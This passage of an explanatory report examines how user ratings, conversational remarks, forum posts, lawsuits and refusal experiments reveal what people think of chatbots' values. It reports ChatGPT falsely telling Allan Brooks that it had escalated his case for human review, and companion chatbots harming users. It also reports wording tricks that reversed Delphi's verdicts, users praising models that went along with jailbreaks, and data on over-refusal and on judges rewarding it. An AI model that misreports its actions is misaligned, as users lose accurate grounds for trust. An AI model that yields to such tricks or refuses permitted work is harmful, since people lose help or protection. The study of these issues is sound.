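These losses come partly from asking only one question. *The State of HUMAINE* describes an alternative from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. People talk to two unnamed models, then compare them on trust and ethics, task performance and two aspects of the conversation, and name an overall winner. The results would at least show when a model wins overall but loses on trust and ethics.

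### Remarks in the next message

Users also react in the conversation itself, without pressing anything. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, drew up the five types of reaction that Liu and colleagues later used. The woman with the question about the phone might respond in any of these ways:

- Rephrasing: "I mean, is it OK to look just once?"
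- Pointing out an error, with a correction: "No, I asked about his messages, not his email."
- Pointing out an error, without a correction: "That's wrong."
- Asking for clarification: "Are you sure that's a crime?"
- Positive feedback: "Thank you, that helps."

The scheme has no type for a moral objection. If she wrote "That's a heartless thing to tell someone", it would probably count as pointing out an error without correcting it, as would a complaint about a wrong date. "But he's lying to me" might not count at all, although it starts a moral argument.

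To find out how common such remarks are, one of the researchers read the first 300 longer conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Removing those that were offensive, unsettling or not in English left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, in 101 instances: 37 rephrasings, 18 errors pointed out with a correction and 13 without, 24 requests for clarification and 9 positive remarks. Leaving out offensive and unsettling conversations made sense for a study of general feedback, but it may have excluded some of the sharpest disagreements about right and wrong.

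Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used a language model to find feedback automatically. In the conversations they had already labelled, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. Its precision (the share of marked passages that were feedback) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of the real feedback that it found) was 0.58. The researchers considered many of the false alarms debatable. For example, one user asked a chat model how it worked, received a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The program labelled that as a request for missing information, and the human reader as a new question.

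The program found 173,859 instances of feedback in the whole collection, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. Users didn't necessarily dislike most of what they read, because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues observe, correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it achieves little. Silence doesn't imply dissatisfaction, since most of the private reactions that Jin and colleagues collected were favourable.

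Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, whose users received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. Feedback was far more common than the earlier count had suggested. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M (Liu and colleagues dropped one faulty conversation) and 30 of 34 from WildChat, and it made up more than half of users' messages later in conversations. Most of it was negative. Two readers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70) but less well on its exact type (0.60).

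Automatic detection was poor on these fully labelled conversations. With improved instructions and worked examples, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. If a company used such a program to count objections, the total would depend heavily on which kinds of remark the program recognised. It could easily miss moral objections, since people can express them without saying that anything is incorrect.

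Liu and colleagues checked how often negative feedback followed a refusal by sampling 1,000 exchanges from each of six groups (positive, negative and randomly chosen exchanges in both collections). Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were no more common before negative feedback than before positive. Most complaints therefore followed answers that attempted the task but disappointed the user. Counting negative remarks is a poor way to find objections to a model's ethical limits, because complaints about ordinary failures far outnumber them.

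Positive feedback doesn't always mean that a model behaved well. An automatic tool rated users' messages as slightly more toxic when the users went on to praise the answer. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreak attempts, in which users encouraged the model to get it to go further. A developer who took this kind of praise as approval of the model's values would be counting failures to refuse as good behavior. The difference in toxicity was small, so this doesn't discredit all praise, but it is a good reason to read what users were praising before counting it.

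### Whether such remarks can improve a model

If users' remarks in conversation are informative, developers should be able to use them to improve a model. Liu and colleagues tried this in several ways, with mixed results. The simplest was to train small models towards answers that users had praised and away from answers they had criticised. When one model, Vicuna, was trained this way on the LMSYS conversations, its score stayed at 6.09 on a set of 80 short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder set.

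Liu and colleagues also tried to use the content of users' criticism. A stronger model rewrote each criticised answer twice, once using the user's remark and once using only the original question. A preference model then compared the two versions. On the LMSYS conversations, the version informed by the remark won only 48% of the time when the preference model was given the remark, and 19% when it wasn't. Training Vicuna on the informed versions gave it a slightly higher score on the short questions than training on the uninformed ones (6.68 against 6.53), but a lower score on the harder set (24.5 against 28.7). They concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

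Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in the evaluation. They suspected LLM judges, language models that grade answers in place of people. To test this, they needed cases with a known right answer, so they took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model damage each one in four ways: swapping cause and effect, leaving out something essential, replacing a name or other key item, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. Two models, one large and one small, then tried to repair the damage with and without simulated user feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

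Feedback helped both models fix more problems. With feedback, the large model fixed 95.6% of the problems in the damaged answers, up from 86.3% without it, and the small model fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%. With the real feedback, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. Yet when an LLM judge compared the large model's repairs of the damaged answers, it preferred those made without feedback 37.8% of the time and those made with it 27.2%, and called the rest ties.

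Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases in which the version made with feedback had fixed the problem and the version made without it had not. If both had fixed it, an LLM judge could reasonably prefer the one made without feedback for being better written. For the damaged answers, the judge chose the corrected version in 54.6% of the large model's cases and 80.9% of the small model's. For the real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%. The researchers suggest that a judge tends to overlook the same problems that a similar model can't fix on its own, and that it gives too much credit for changes of style.

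If they are right, the discouraging comparisons in Liu and colleagues' study may partly reflect the preference model and the LLM judge that scored them. Other noise would remain, because automatic detection misses most feedback and users praise models for going along with jailbreaks. The 2026 experiments did not test misleading praise, because the researchers left out positive feedback. They also had models revise single answers and did not train any, so the effect on training has not been shown.

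The results from real conversations are weaker than those from the damaged answers. A language model judged whether each repair had dealt with the user's complaint, and a person checked a sample of its judgments. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real ones, so the figures of 34% and 54% rest on uncertain labels. The test is also somewhat circular, because a model that has seen a complaint will do better at addressing it, whether or not the complaint was justified.

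The evidence also has little to do with values. The damaged answers contained errors of fact, logic or completeness. For the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another model to keep only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It kept 47.9% and discarded feedback that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but people often disagree about whether a moral objection should apply to everyone. The woman may think that nobody should have to trust a liar, and a model would have to decide whether that was a correction or her opinion.

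### Leaving and other behaviour

Developers can also record implicit feedback, such as whether users ask for another answer or stop replying. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to use such signals to identify a chatbot's good messages. They reasoned that a message was probably poor if the user left after it, but they called this and their other signals "coarse proxy" measures.

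This kind of record covers everyone, including people who would never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it avoids one selection effect. But it reveals even less about people's reasons. The woman might close the app because the advice offended her or because it persuaded her to put the phone down. Staying is also ambiguous, since in the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, people who were still typing after several turns were often still trying to get the answer they had first asked for.

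## Posts, complaints and reports made outside the product

Users may share a chatbot's answers with other people. The woman who asked about her partner's phone could post a screenshot on a forum, where strangers might defend the advice, mock it, or reply that their own chatbot had told them to look. Outside researchers can read such posts, but they rarely see the ratings that developers collect. The posts include only the exchanges that someone chose to publish.

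### From a forum thread to a regulator

Many complaints start as forum posts. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes a post by a user of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. A bot had called the user's character, a woman on forearm crutches, a "low-value woman". The post received 529 upvotes and 97 comments. Some commenters described similar experiences, and others suggested telling the developers or changing the bot's settings. Feedback buttons don't let users complain together like this. But an upvote is as ambiguous as a thumbs-up, since it can express agreement, sympathy or amusement.

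Journalists write about some of these posts, and volunteers add the stories to incident databases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, has an entry on Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts to anyone who asked. The entry groups three press reports under one incident, although the public submitted millions of questions to the model. The number of entries therefore reflects what people wrote up more than how often systems fail.

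Complaints can also reach regulators and courts, which can demand records that forum users never see. Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about the risks to minors from Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. The authority fined Replika's parent company 5 million euros in 2025, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites that case as a reason to study what companion chatbots say to people in private.

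### Turning posts into data

Private conversations with AI companions are hard to obtain, so Zhang's team used ones that people had published. They downloaded 110,258 posts and 40,243 images, mostly screenshots, covering six years of the Reddit forum r/replika up to March 2023. A program extracted the text from the images and attributed text on the left of the screen to Replika and text on the right to the user. After discarding images without usable text, the team had 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

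The researchers then looked for harmful behaviour by Replika, partly by reading and partly with the help of AI. They found it in 10,371 excerpts and sorted it into six classes:

- relational transgression, meaning the kinds of wrong that people do to partners and friends
- harassment
- verbal abuse
- self-harm
- misinformation and disinformation
- privacy violations

They also distinguished four roles (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler) based on how much the chatbot did to start the harm and how much it took part. The roles matter for fixing the system, because a chatbot that insults people unprompted has a different fault from one that goes along with a user's plan to self-harm.

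The 10,371 excerpts are 29.3% of the total, but the share of all Replika conversations that were harmful could be very different. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million conversations (0.01%) are harmful. If users post excerpts from 5% of the harmful conversations and one in 100,000 of the others, the forum receives about 50 harmful excerpts and 100 harmless ones. A third of the excerpts are then harmful, over 3,000 times the true rate. The excerpts could also understate harm, since people may be too ashamed to post the worst conversations. As with thumb ratings, nobody can correct for either error from the counts alone.

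The figure doesn't count complaints either, because the researchers decided which excerpts were harmful. A user may have posted an excerpt containing an insult because they found it funny. Each excerpt came with the user's own post, so a further study could compare the researchers' judgment with the user's.

Fan and colleagues searched seven social media platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, for posts complaining about discriminatory remarks by AI companions. They picked 77 that were detailed, relevant and widely discussed. This is purposive sampling, in which researchers choose the cases they expect to learn the most from. It is useful for identifying kinds of harm but not for estimating how common each kind is.

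The next step is coding, in which readers label passages and group the labels into themes. Two researchers coded the posts together with interviews of 20 experienced users and identified six types of bias: misogyny, bias against LGBTQ+ people, appearance bias, ableism, racism and socioeconomic bias. Misogyny appeared in 48 posts and LGBTQ+ bias in 30, so at least one post must have counted as both. The search terms had included "misogyny", "homophobia", "ableism", "fat", "racism" and "classism", so it is less surprising that the findings match them. A search for "manipulative" or "disloyal" would have found other complaints.

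Researchers who want to count posts by category usually have two people label the same posts separately, then report their agreement, often as Cohen's kappa. Fan and colleagues instead discussed their disagreements and calculated no score, which is normal for their method, reflexive thematic analysis. Their examples are still informative, but nobody knows whether another pair of readers would have reached the same figures of 48 and 30. Even a high kappa would show only that the labels were repeatable, and the posts could still be unrepresentative.

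A screenshot can also leave out the reason for a remark. People who create AI companions write personalities and backstories for them, so a cruel line may come from the character the user wrote. Some users in a study by Fan and colleagues explained bias this way, seeing the AI as a "cosplayer", while others saw it as a machine or a baby. A researcher would need the character's settings and the earlier conversation to know whether the model added the prejudice itself.

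### Users as auditors

Despite these problems, public reaction can reveal faults that professional testers miss. An algorithm audit involves querying a system repeatedly and drawing conclusions from its outputs, according to a definition quoted in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). Experts usually run such audits, but Shen, DeVos and colleagues noticed in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) that ordinary users do something similar when they run into a problem and start to investigate it.

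They divide the process into four stages, which the case of Twitter's image cropping illustrates. First, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only him. Second, he pointed this out, which drew attention to the problem. Third, other users tested the cropping with their own pictures, building on one another's findings and posting evidence for and against a racial pattern. The fourth stage is a remedy, which not every such audit reaches. Twitter had tested the system for bias before using it, but people used it in ways its team had not anticipated.

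Shen and colleagues also cite a company that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After the release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The testers had checked for the prejudices they had in mind, and this wasn't one of them. People who worship in a mosque would notice the mistake immediately, but testers may lack that experience. Some faults also appear only in circumstances that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

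The best argument for taking public reaction seriously is that it can reveal faults nobody thought to test for. A test measures how often a known fault occurs, and millions of users with different lives will think of more possible faults than any team can. A single well-documented post is enough to identify a fault, so for this purpose it doesn't matter that the people who post are unrepresentative.

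A chatbot's values are harder to audit this way because its answers vary with the earlier conversation and partly by chance, whereas anyone could upload the same photograph to Twitter and look at the crop. One user interviewed by Fan and colleagues tested an AI character that had rejected the user's advances because the user was poor. The user wrote that years had passed and brought a billion dollars, and the character declared its love. Changing one detail and watching the result is good practice, but a single trial can't rule out chance or a character written to be greedy. Users must also agree on what counts as a fault, which is harder for the question about the partner's phone, where many people would defend either answer, than for an error like calling a mosque a church.

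### Delphi and its visitors

The public tested a model's moral judgement directly in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI opened a website called Ask Delphi. Visitors described a situation, and the Delphi model returned a short verdict such as "It's rude." According to the accompanying paper, *Delphi* (2021), the model was meant to learn, for example, that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

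*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Delphi had learned from 1.7 million judgements, mainly from educated, white US crowdworkers. Some of the situations came from r/AmITheAsshole, but paid workers supplied the verdicts, not the forum's voters. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, Delphi agreed with human norms 92.1% of the time in the lab and a little over 80% outside it. The site received 3 million different queries within a few weeks.

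Each of Delphi's verdicts came with a link for sharing it on Twitter, and the worst ones spread quickly. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) listed several, including that Somalia is "dangerous", that a white supremacist slogan is acceptable, and that being straight is more morally acceptable than being gay.

Visitors also discovered that they could change a verdict with a few words. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable "if it makes everyone happy", and labelled making pancakes "without apologizing" as rude. Having an abortion was "okay", but "aborting a baby" was "murder". People passed these tricks on, and the AI Weirdness blog post *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?* credited another user with noticing the effect of "without apologizing". The post also reported that adding "if I really want to" got Delphi to rate murder as acceptable.

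Delphi's reversals reveal more than its single bad answers. Someone who condemns genocide wouldn't approve of it because they were told it would make everyone happy, so the change suggests that Delphi was responding to cheerful wording and had no stable view of killing. But visitors were looking for failures and shared the most shocking ones, so the screenshots can't show how often Delphi misjudged ordinary questions. The figure of about 80% has a similar weakness, because it depends on which questions people happened to ask.

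According to Colin Allen and Brett Karlan in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the makers added a disclaimer within days, then terms that visitors had to accept before asking anything. The makers also added filters, and some of the silliest verdicts disappeared, including one against violently mashing potatoes for one's children. The makers admitted that they had not expected people to be so adversarial. Allen and Karlan thought they should have, given what had happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

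Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Shen and colleagues recount that in less than 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down. The public had helped to create the behaviour it then condemned, so Tay's messages were poor evidence of the values it expressed before users corrupted it. They were good evidence that Microsoft had released a system that strangers could corrupt. Delphi didn't learn from its visitors in real time, so the faults they exposed were already in the system.

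Delphi's makers later used the visitors' questions to improve it. They selected 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about gender, race or other social identities, and asked at least three annotators to check each of Delphi's answers and correct the wrong ones. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the checked answers and the original data.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them (about 105 statements) and Delphi+ with 0.7% (about 57). With "should have the right" in place of "have the right", the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%. This is an improvement, but the test used plain statements about rights, without the tricks of wording that visitors had used. To handle those tricks,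 the team built another version that combined Delphi with explicit rules such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better on hostile queries from the demo and 2.0% worse on the original test.

The public supplied questions, and its laughter and outrage showed the developers where to look for problems, but paid annotators decided the right answers. This avoids treating the loudest visitors as moral authorities, though the standard still comes from the same sort of people who originally set it.

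Most public criticism of Delphi concerned particular answers, but Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They pointed out that the training data mixed moral judgements with other kinds, since drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is unwise rather than immoral. Delphi's makers had described it as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right. Talat and colleagues replied that a system that answers a new question with "It's wrong" is telling someone what to do, whatever its makers intend. They also argued that averaging opinions can't replace ethics, because people work out their norms by arguing and dissenting, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for its verdicts. In a revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they called such models unsafe "at any accuracy".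 If they are right, feedback on bad answers would not have solved the problem.

Yejin Choi, who helped lead the project, told GeekWire that teaching a child right from wrong doesn't make the child a moral authority. The 2025 paper says that Delphi isn't ready to guide people's daily decisions, and suggests combining crowd judgements with principles of justice that can overrule shared prejudices. These replies make the makers' intentions clear, but the website was named after an oracle and still gave a verdict to visitors who typed in real dilemmas.

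Other researchers used the demo more systematically. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tried to identify which moral theory best fitted Delphi's answers. It notes that some questions can't help with this. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties, would probably both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. Researchers need questions on which the theories disagree, and visitors looking for a shocking screenshot had no reason to seek those out.

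### When a companion changes

Many people who protest about AI companions are attached to them, unlike Delphi's visitors. Boles describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts written around the time of two updates. The first was in February 2023, when Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play after the Italian authority had raised concerns about minors. The second was in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 a few months after the public outcry over GPT-4o's flattery. Users reportedly found GPT-5 colder and less sycophantic.

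The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this loss also mentioned mental health, as did 15% of the ChatGPT ones.

Comparing the same forum before and after a change is better than counting posts at one time, because many of the forum's peculiarities stay the same. But a rise in the share of negative posts from 13% to 38% wouldn't mean that a quarter of Replika's users had turned against it. If a forum has 13 negative posts and 87 others, 40 more complaints would produce that rise, even if nobody else changed their mind. De Freitas also warns that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users and may react more strongly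 than most.

Grief of this kind is a poor guide to what people think of a chatbot's values. Someone can miss the old version and still think the new one gives more honest advice. Some protesters may be making a moral complaint, such as that a company shouldn't sell intimacy and then withdraw it overnight, but that is a complaint about the company. The study sorted posts by sentiment, emotion, expressions of loss and mentions of mental health, so it would have counted an accusation of wrongdoing as negative, like a post from someone who was heartbroken, and probably as angry.

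Attachment and moral judgement can also occur together. One woman told Fan and colleagues that when her AI boyfriend said something discriminatory, it felt as if a friend had betrayed her. She objected on moral grounds, and her affection made the remark hurt more. The intensity of a protest therefore doesn't show how serious the fault is, and its size doesn't show whose interests are at stake. The adults who had lost a romantic partner could fill a forum with posts, while the children the Italian authority wanted to protect had little reason to write any.

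### Allan Brooks tries to file a report

Some serious complaints go almost unnoticed. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of the conversation, with Brooks's permission.

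When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. He asked whether that was true, and it said it had triggered a manual flag in addition to an automatic one. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". But OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

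Brooks doubted the chatbot and wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, the team explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He protested that this was a serious report and asked the team to escalate it. The next reply was a general message about chatbots' mistakes, advising him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again, with files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone able to act had read them.

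A less sceptical user would have stopped after the first assurance, believing the report had been filed. Adler mentions another man in distress, later killed in an encounter with police, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. A developer that counts the reports it receives would miss such people, who may be the ones the chatbot has misled most. A small number of serious complaints is therefore weak evidence that serious harm is rare. In Brooks's case there was other evidence. When Adler examined ChatGPT's messages, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged them.

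A profile in *The New York Times* made Brooks's story widely known. Other complaints have reached the courts, including those from some US state attorneys general, who sued OpenAI in October 2026.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which would help establish how often such conversations happen. But plaintiffs select the worst cases, and until a court rules, their account is only one side of the dispute. A court could also find that a company misled the public about safety without deciding what its chatbot should say to someone in Brooks's position.

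## How users judge refusals on ethical grounds

Suppose the woman who asked about her partner's phone now asks how to get past its lock screen. The chatbot declines because secretly going through someone's phone would violate his privacy. This is an ethical refusal, meaning one made on moral or safety grounds rather than because the model is unable to help. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), refusals embed moral judgements that reflect values a system has learned or its developers have programmed into it. If she gives this answer a thumbs-down, she can't be complaining about its length or a mistake about the law. Refusals therefore look like a good test of whether bad ratings mean users reject a system's values.

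### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how users vote on refusals in Chatbot Arena. The study covered 49,938 comparisons, each with a single question, and excluded longer conversations, in which users might have been trying to get around a refusal.

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. Ethical refusals cited harm, law or morality, while technical refusals cited the model's limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. A third group, disclaimers, mentioned a concern or a limit but still attempted the task. The classifier matched the human label on 88% of test answers.

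Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and ethical disclaimers won 27%, so users accepted a moral warning much more readily when it came with help. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the question, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21.

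Users preferred ethical refusals somewhat more often when the prompt appeared harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as violence and hate speech, flagged 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. They won most often on prompts flagged as illegal activity or hate speech (15–17%), though only 41 refusals concerned hate speech. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games, and users who voted against those refusals may well have been right that the requests were harmless.

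Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer, by about 9 percentage points for a refusal one standard deviation above the average length. Longer refusals can explain the decision or suggest an alternative, but Pasch measured only their length and similarity to the question, so the study can't show whether users valued the explanations or the alternatives.

### What the votes reward

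A developer who wants to win votes has a reason to make its model refuse less. Suppose a model wins 36% of its comparisons and then starts refusing 10% of prompts on ethical grounds. Its average win rate falls to about 33%:

0.9 × 36% + 0.1 × 8% = 33.2%

If a tie counts as half a win, the loss equals about 16 Elo points, more than the gap between o3 and the experimental Maverick. The developer could regain those points by having its model answer every request, including those it was right to refuse.

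Training on users' remarks can have the same effect, even when few of them concern refusals. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 186,000 examples from WildChat, using each user's next message as a sign of how good the previous answer was. They noticed that users often objected when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. They used a language model to search for such cases and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data.

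Peng and colleagues tested the effect of these few corrections on the smaller of their two reward models, using sensitive prompts that each came with a refusal and an answer that complied. The model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the corrections, but only 28.5% without them. On harmless prompts, where it should have preferred the helpful answer, it was more accurate without the corrections (97.0% against 72.0%). The uncorrected model had learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. However, the corrections replaced users' judgements with a language model's classification of which refusals were justified.

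### Users and LLM judges disagree

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same arena comparisons to two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The table shows the percentages of wins, losses and ties for each kind of answer. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
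| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, partly because GPT-4o called fewer ties. If GPT-4o had matched users' judgments except for splitting those extra ties evenly between wins and losses, ethical refusals would have won about 19% of the time and lost 62%. They actually won 31% and lost 50%, so GPT-4o was more lenient towards them than users were. For technical refusals, the same calculation gives almost exactly GPT-4o's actual results. Llama 3 was also more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, though less so than GPT-4o, and it was harsher than users on technical ones.

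Pasch suggests that LLM judges favour ethical refusals because their developers trained them to value safety, but the study couldn't observe that training. If the explanation is right, an LLM judge's approval of a refusal partly reflects the developer's opinion. A developer that used such judges in training could produce a model that refuses too often but still gets good ratings from the judges.

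Pasch deliberately doesn't say whether users or LLM judges are right. Users' votes better predict whether people will be satisfied, but neither users nor LLM judges reliably show whether a refusal was justified. A good evaluator would support refusals of dangerous requests and mark down needless ones, whereas an overall win rate combines the two. Users distinguish between them only slightly (11% versus 7%). To find out whether LLM judges do better, researchers could ask people who had not made the requests which refusals were justified, then compare the judges' choices with their answers.

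### Refusals under controlled conditions

Experiments can vary the refusal while keeping the request the same. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 US participants to rate eight responses each, or 3,840 in all. Before each one, participants read a request and the motive they should imagine having. One request was for classic jokes, and the motive was either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find jokes that could be used to offend people. The response took one of five forms:

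- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offered a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gave general information but no usable detail
- a full answer

Participants preferred full answers regardless of the motive they had been given. Their next choice was partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom used partial compliance, and the six reward models often ranked it below the other kinds of refusal.

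Participants also rated how well each response handled ethical considerations. These ratings depended far more on what the chatbot did than on whether the imagined motive was innocent or malicious. People may therefore let their satisfaction influence their answer even when asked for a moral judgement. But the experiment doesn't show that they approve of helping with serious harm. The requests were worded neutrally, the researchers had screened every response for harmful content, and a participant told to imagine wanting offensive material received ordinary old jokes.

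Good ratings for partial compliance could also hide a moral objection to the practice. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that the model is refusing. The woman might ask how to unlock the phone and receive general remarks about how phone locks work. She could rate this answer well because she hadn't noticed the refusal, but badly if she learned that the chatbot had held back on purpose.

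People also dislike refusals that have no moral content. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants rated responses to 18 factual questions. Some responses were correct, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

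These refusals said only that the AI was unable to answer, sometimes adding that it had found too little information or that its sources conflicted. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. These refusals expressed no values for participants to reject, so not getting an answer is enough to produce very low ratings.

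### A natural experiment in the logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing conversations to study users who needed the answers they asked for, unlike participants in an experiment. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. For example, one request for a story about a character hypnotising her cousin appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. If only chance decides who is refused, any difference in what users do next is an effect of the refusal.

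Exact repeats are too rare to give a precise estimate, so Kireyev also used requests that were merely similar. A language model labelled the first answer in each conversation as a refusal or not. The method then represented the content of the request as a list of numbers and added a score for how risky it was. From these, a statistical model estimated how likely the user would have been to send another message if the chatbot had answered. With Y equal to 1 if the user continues and 0 if not, the effect of refusal is:

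effect = average of [Y after a refusal − Y after an answer], over the conversations with refusals

Nobody can observe both values for the same conversation, so the model has to estimate the second. For one of the nine refusals of the hypnosis story, it estimated a 29% chance that the user would have continued if the chatbot had answered. The user left, so that conversation counted as a loss of 0.29. A further step corrects the estimates using what users did after the chatbot answered similar requests.

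People who make risky requests often leave early whatever the answer, so comparing users who were refused with everyone else would be misleading. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment the difference was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models, some of them with two groups of conversations. Thirteen of these combinations of model and group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that a user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Across three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024, the estimated effect shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 and then 9.8 points, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend. The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, so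 they come from older models, and the refusals and people's expectations may have changed since.

The effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. With GPT-4o, the drop after a refusal was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in a sample selected for risky requests. Some people who make such requests expect refusals and keep trying. When users wrote again after a refusal, 58% of their messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used tactics typical of jailbreaks. Refusals may therefore annoy users without driving them away.

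The method works only if nothing besides content and risk affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Jailbreak tricks that aren't reflected in the numbers could affect both. Kireyev also counted technical refusals together with ethical ones, so the results can't show how much of the loss was due to moral objections.

### Why the logs contain few complaints about refusals

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that refusals were no more common before negative remarks than before positive ones. Refusals are rare, so they would cause only a small share of negative remarks even if everyone hated them. But if users strongly disliked them, refusals should still have been more common before negative remarks than before positive ones.

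One reason they weren't may be that dissatisfied users close the chat after a refusal, which leaves no next message to classify. Kireyev's results suggest that this happens with some models, although a loss of 3 to 17 points is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. Arena voters also see the refusal beside another model's answer, which may make it look worse than it does alone. Finally, Liu and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference, because fewer than 1% of WildChat answers were refusals and each sample of 1,000 exchanges therefore contained fewer than ten.

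### Values, manner or lack of help

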